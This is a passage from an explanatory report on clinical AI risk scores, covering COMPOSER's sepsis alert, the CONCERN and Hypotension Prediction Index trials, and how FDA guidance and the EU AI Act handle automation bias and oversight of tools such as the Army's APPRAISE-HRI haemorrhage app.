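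COMPOSER, the algorithm behind the San Diego alert, is the best-documented case of a tool in hospital use that can withhold its predictions. It looks for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and kills more patients the later treatment begins. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, explain how it handles unfamiliar patients:

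1. It condenses the patient's measurements, and how recent they are, into a short set of numbers.
2. It compares these numbers with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis.
3. If they resemble neither group closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate".
4. Otherwise, a neural network calculates the risk of sepsis.

COMPOSER withholds predictions for one of the two kinds of uncertainty, a lack of similar cases, and for errors or gaps in the data. It checks for these before calculating risk, so a patient with a middling risk still gets a score if the algorithm has many similar cases to compare with.

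In tests on hospital records, with over six million predictions, the tool withheld about 20% as indeterminate when the patient did not have sepsis and 8% when the patient did. The rates were higher in intensive care, where it withheld about a quarter of its predictions for patients without sepsis. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant prediction withheld.

These rates make an indeterminate result mildly reassuring, because it is 0.4 times as common before sepsis as at other times. The developers arranged this by setting how readily the tool rejected each group of patients. If a haemorrhage tool failed because blood loss had made the patient's fingers cold, an indeterminate result would instead be a warning sign. Clinicians can't know whether an indeterminate result is reassuring or worrying unless the tool's makers measure this ratio and tell them.

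Withholding predictions also seemed to reduce false alarms. At a second hospital system, COMPOSER raised about 85% fewer false alarms in intensive care than a simpler neural network that always gave an answer. But the share of alarms that were true hardly changed, at 24% compared with 23%. Nurses would have been interrupted far less often, which should help with alarm fatigue, but they would have had little more reason to believe each alarm.

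Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by cause and assigning an action to each group, such as ordering more blood tests when data are missing.

The alert that nurses received in San Diego did not show when the tool had withheld a prediction. It appeared when a nurse opened the record of a patient whose score was above a threshold. Neither indeterminate cases nor low scores raised an alert, and Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate cases. The outcome study therefore can't show how clinicians respond to abstention. The experiment in which clinicians read "the model defers to you" and then missed more treatments remains better evidence on that question.

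### Deaths before and after the sepsis alert

The outcome study covered 6,217 emergency patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the alert and 1,152 from the five months after. The in-hospital death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. Boussina and colleagues report a larger benefit of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives, because their statistical model predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The model accounted for the season, how ill the patients were and how crowded the departments were.

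More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the assumption that deaths would have risen without the alert. The adjustment is reasonable, since the alert began in December and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. But without the adjustment, the fall of 0.8 points amounts to about nine lives and could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Five months is also too short to show whether nurses would keep responding to the alert.

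Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month and, at first, closed only about 6% without answering. In about 55% of cases, the nurse chose "Will notify MD immediately", and those patients received antibiotics sooner. For one example patient, the estimated wait was 7.7 hours after that answer, compared with 14.5 hours after "No infection suspected". The alert may have sped up treatment, but nurses probably also called the doctor for patients who looked sicker, and those patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

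Many of these calls must have been false alarms. In the earlier tests, about 20% of COMPOSER's emergency alarms were true. If that rate still held, about 47 of the 235 alerts a month were true. Nurses made about 129 promises a month to notify a doctor, so at least 82 of those promises would have concerned patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues did not study what happened to such patients, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

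The alert also listed the main reasons for the score. Every nurse saw the list, so the study can't show whether it helped anyone recognise a false alarm.

*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used COMPOSER's score, which runs from 0 to 11, to label patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. It labeled sepsis "probable" at 6 or above and "possible" below that, based on a definition of "probable" as at least a 50% chance. A hospital that displayed these labels for all emergency patients would have to recheck the cut-off, because far fewer of those patients have sepsis.

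### A score that makes nurses' concern visible

The strongest evidence that a risk score can save lives comes from a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system for patients on hospital wards. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system calculates an "easy-to-read" risk score every hour from how often and when nurses assess each patient. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often, sometimes before the vital signs change.

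According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, the developers wanted to display this because colleagues rarely read nurses' notes, and electronic records have no equivalent of a coloured sheet at the front of a paper chart or a worrying value circled in red. The score gives doctors and other nurses a signal they would otherwise have missed.

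The trial, published in 2025, covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. Researchers randomly assigned whole units to use the system or continue as usual. They did not randomise individual patients because a doctor who had learned from some patients' scores might treat the others differently too. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The American Medical Informatics Association gives the reduction in the risk of death as 35.6%. The raw rates give a reduction of about 42%, so the lower figure probably reflects adjustment for differences between patients. Stays were also more than half a day shorter in units with the system.

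Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after study, but the trial compared the whole system with no system. The benefit could therefore have come from an accurate algorithm, a clear screen or more conversations between nurses and doctors. A plain list of the patients whom nurses were checking often might have worked equally well.

A score like this, which depends on recorded checks, would be of little use to a medic working alone because it would reflect the medic's own worry. A medic who took it as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice. The score could also fail when the workload is heaviest. If a nurse or medic is too busy to check a patient or record the check, the score may stay low even as the patient gets worse.

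### One number in the operating theatre

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a number from 0 to 100 that anaesthetists use as a warning of low blood pressure. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, the index's algorithm uses 23 features of the pressure wave in an artery to estimate how likely the mean pressure is to fall below 65 mmHg in the next few minutes. Long periods below that level can damage the heart, kidneys and brain.

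Early validation studies put the index's sensitivity and specificity above 80%. If both were exactly 80%, an alarm would be four times as likely when blood pressure is about to fall as when it isn't. If a fall were coming 10% of the time, only 31% of alarms would be true. That rate is tolerable if the anaesthetist can check the patient quickly and treatment does little harm.

The score alone does not show clinicians when to act. In *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (2024), treatment began above 85. *Year in Review 2025* summarises a lung surgery trial that used a threshold of 70. A reading of 78 would therefore have prompted treatment only in the lung surgery trial.

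Both trials found less low blood pressure with the index. In the 2024 trial, which had 60 patients, the average depth below 65 mmHg over the whole operation was 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 without it. However, anaesthetists using the index also treated patients before the pressure fell, while the others waited until it was below 65. Anaesthetists could also have started early without any algorithm, for example by treating every patient at a mean pressure of 72.

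The main dispute about the hypotension prediction index is whether it predicts better than the current blood pressure alone. A patient whose mean arterial pressure is 67 mmHg is far more likely to drop below 65 within minutes than one at 90, so an index that mostly restated the current pressure could still predict well. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, note that researchers disagree about how reliable the earlier validation studies are. Their observational study compared the index with simple pressure thresholds on how much warning each gave, what share of its alarms were true and how many episodes of hypotension it missed. Anaesthetists can already see the pressure on the monitor, so the index is worth displaying only if it does better than a threshold on at least one of these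 measures.

A fairer trial would give the comparison group an equally active treatment plan. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (2025) included such a group, as well as an index group and a standard-care group. Patients in the index group had low blood pressure for a median of 7 minutes, compared with 46 minutes under standard care. But each group had only about 25 patients, so the trial could have detected an added effect of the index over the treatment plan alone only if that effect was large.

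Less time at low pressure has not clearly led to better health. In the lung surgery trial, 5 of 75 patients in the index group had kidney injury afterwards, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group. With only eight cases, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm.

The lung surgery trial also left anaesthetists little room to judge the index. Once it reached 70, a protocol required them to check whether the patient would respond to fluid, then how well the heart was pumping, and to choose the treatment accordingly. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain alarm, because clinicians check the cause instead of automatically giving a dose. A haemorrhage protocol could similarly require a second examination after a high score. But a trial of this kind tests the protocol, so it can't show whether an anaesthetist would have recognised a false alarm.

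Experience may not teach them to do so either. If the index rises, the anaesthetist gives a drug and blood pressure stays normal, the drug may have prevented a fall, or the pressure may have stayed normal without it. A medic who gives blood after a high-risk reading faces the same problem if the casualty then remains stable.

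## What regulators require makers to test and show

The FDA has reviewed only some of the decision-support software that clinicians in the United States use, because not all of it legally counts as a medical device. Whether a tool counts depends partly on how much time its users have to make a decision.

### When advice counts as a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria:

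1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), reissued on 29 January, is the FDA's current final guidance on these criteria, though it isn't legally binding. In it, the FDA takes the view that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4 because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. On that view, a tool that helps a medic choose whom to evacuate is a device, even if it explains its advice well.

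The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act urgently and can't properly consider other information. On automation bias, it cites only a 2004 conference paper. The time-limit experiments described earlier only partly support the claim, since hurrying had a large effect on some lay people but little on pathologists. Urgency doesn't always make people more compliant, but it is a good reason to review a tool before its release.

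Some examples in the guidance are close to triage. In one, software that uses a radiologist's findings to advise whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre is a device. By the same logic, an American app that advised ambulance crews whether to choose a trauma centre would also be a device.

Haemorrhage tools that read a monitor also fail Criterion 1. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, and one of its examples is software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings. APPRAISE-HRI uses minute-by-minute readings. An app that used a single pulse and blood pressure typed in by the medic might pass Criterion 1, but the urgency of the decision would still make it a device.

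### What changed in 2026

The 2026 revision made it easier to sell some risk scores without FDA review, but not those for emergencies.

| | September 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Score or probability for a specific condition | Fails Criterion 3, so the software is a device | The FDA won't enforce device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
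| Urgent decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |

The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still intends to regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA's guidance gives examples of acceptable scores without stating that scoring is always allowed. Hospitals that buy a score the FDA has not reviewed will have to check for themselves whether its probabilities are well calibrated for their patients.

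For urgent decisions, the revision mostly changes where the rule appears. The National Law Review noted that the revision still mentioned time-critical software under Criterion 3, possibly by oversight. The 29 January version deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the new approach, although several examples still describe urgent tools as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". A haemorrhage tool is a device under either version.

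The revision also dropped the FDA's 2022 argument that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. The evidence for this is mixed, as the list of five diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect. The new version instead advises makers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available.

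### APPRAISE-HRI's device class

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The APPRAISE-HRI app is in Class II under 21 CFR 870.2220, which covers devices that monitor the circulation and notify the user at a "clinically meaningful decision point". The Army applied on 28 September 2023 and the FDA cleared the app 190 days later, according to the database entry *K233249*.

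The Army used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA took this route. The Army compared its app, APPRAISE-HRI, with Fifth Eye's Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability. The two use different inputs and algorithms and serve different patients in different places, but the FDA accepted them as equivalent. The FDA relied on the Army's own tests to show that these differences raised no new safety questions. APPRAISE-HRI has its own product code for military use, and Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2220* lists only one device under that code.

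### The risks that the FDA named

Class II devices must meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device. The order that created this device type, published in the Federal Register (2022), names two ways in which such a device could delay treatment or make it incorrect:

- **The output is wrong** because of a software malfunction or an algorithm error. The maker must address this with software checks, performance tests, clinical data and labelling.
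- **The user misinterprets the output.** The maker must address this with a usability assessment and labelling.

The usability assessment has to cover misinterpretation, while the controls for wrong outputs mainly concern the software. Neither fully covers over-reliance, because a medic can read the risk level correctly and still be wrong to follow it.

In November 2020, four months before it classified Fifth Eye's device, the FDA classified a similar device, software that predicts whether a patient will respond to fluid. That order, published in the Federal Register (2024), lists as a risk inappropriate or missed treatment "due to over-reliance on software recommendation". It requires a human-factors assessment, and clinical testing that examines how the algorithm's recommendations relate to the treatment given and to patient outcomes. Labelling must explain how users' input errors affect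 the recommendations.

Even this stricter rule doesn't explicitly require makers to show wrong recommendations to users and count how many the users follow. But it gives an FDA reviewer a clear reason to ask for such a test. The FDA may have treated the two devices differently because one recommends a treatment and the other only indicates a condition. That distinction matters less to a medic who only has to decide which patients go on the helicopter.

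### What the label must contain

The labelling for APPRAISE-HRI's device type must describe:

- the sensors that work with the device, and what it measures
- factors that may affect the output
- how to interpret the output, with a warning to use it alongside other information
- the key assumptions behind the calculation
- the validation study, with confidence intervals for performance in all intended groups of users' patients

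The rule doesn't require makers to show any of these facts on the screen beside a result. It also doesn't require a confidence score, a signal-quality warning or a notice that the algorithm has withheld a prediction. Makers must set quality standards for incoming sensor data and reduce the effect of component failures on accuracy, but they can do both without telling the medic how good the current signal is.

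The FDA's decision-support guidance is more demanding on this point, although it describes software that is exempt from device rules. For software to meet Criterion 4 of the exemption, the FDA recommends that its output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient. This gives makers of tools for less urgent decisions an incentive to show these problems. A tool for time-critical decisions can't gain the exemption by showing them, even though its users may need the warning more.

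The FDA also depends heavily on the label to prevent over-reliance. It regulates software for urgent decisions because hurried users can't adequately consider other information, yet makers use the label to tell those users to consider it. A warning in a manual is unlikely to give a medic with three casualties more time to do so.

### What the Army tested with medics

The clearance summary, as republished by Innolitics, describes a "summative" usability study, meaning a final test of the finished design with its intended users. Army medics rated their agreement with statements in a questionnaire. They found it easy to determine a patient's haemorrhage risk and to follow the instructions, and they agreed that the app would help identify patients at risk. The summary also states that participants could interpret the output correctly.

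The public summary doesn't give the number of medics, the cases they saw or how many mistakes they made, and it doesn't mention any test of how they responded to a wrong output. The Army may have done more than the summary describes, since a public summary is much shorter than the full application. But on the published evidence, the FDA cleared the app on the basis that medics understood it, without a demonstration that they could tell when to disregard it.

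The validation study described earlier tested the algorithm on recorded vital signs, without medics using it. It therefore measured how often the levels were wrong but not how often a medic would have followed them.

The Army could easily have combined these two studies. It already had recordings from hundreds of patients whom the algorithm had put at the wrong level for their eventual diagnosis, and it could have shown medics some of those recordings along with some from patients the algorithm had classified correctly.

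### The limits on APPRAISE-HRI's use

The clearance limits the app to military healthcare providers screening US service members after a physical injury. The app is for prescription use, and at clearance it worked with only one vital-signs monitor, the ZOLL Propaq M. The Army expected medics to receive training before first using it. The validation covered adults aged 18 to 90 who were on the way to hospital or in an emergency department.

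The app is meant to provide "situational awareness" and to separate casualties who need emergency evacuation from those who may not be at risk of haemorrhage. It is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". The distinction between informing and directing treatment makes sense in a hospital, where a doctor can follow a warning with an examination and a scan, but for a medic with few other sources of information, sorting casualties for evacuation comes close to directing their treatment.

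The screen continuously shows the heart rate and both blood-pressure readings beside the risk level, so a medic can check the inputs. The summary doesn't report whether the usability study tested if medics would notice a faulty reading.

### Draft guidance for AI-enabled devices

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should include in their applications. It defines transparency as making important information accessible and understandable, and recommends giving users that information at the right time and in the right place. Makers can present it on the screen or through alerts as well as in a manual.

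The draft asks makers to describe:

- who will interpret the output, and what training those people will have
- how much the device automates, compared with current care
- any quality indicators, heatmaps or image overlays that users can switch on or off
- any alert thresholds that users can change, and how well the device performs at each preset setting
- how these choices could affect users' decisions

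The last item is especially relevant to confidence displays. A maker that added an optional confidence score to a haemorrhage app would have to consider how the score affects decisions, as well as whether it is accurate. However, these recommendations on describing a device don't tell makers to display a score. They also don't specify what evidence of an effect on decisions is adequate, so a maker could answer with an argument instead of an experiment.

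The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA put the final version on its "B-list" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, which contains documents the agency will publish "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). The same list included the final version of its guidance on reporting human-factors tests. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was again among the agency's priorities. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a separate discussion paper about generative AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI devices by June.

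### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses automation bias directly. Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret the output.

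Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Its maker must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it, or stop the system

Neither article prescribes a confidence display, such as a percentage or range, or a test of whether users reject wrong outputs. A maker might try to satisfy the requirement on automation bias with a training slide, but awareness alone may not help, as Li and colleagues found when they told people that an AI was overconfident.

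As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it also proposed that the two articles no longer apply directly to medical devices. Neither article bound device makers in late 2026.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore give its medics a haemorrhage app without meeting Article 13 or 14, while a company selling the same app to civilian ambulance services would have to meet them once the rules applied. The US Army took its app through the FDA's civilian process, so its medics have a public record of how the algorithm performed.
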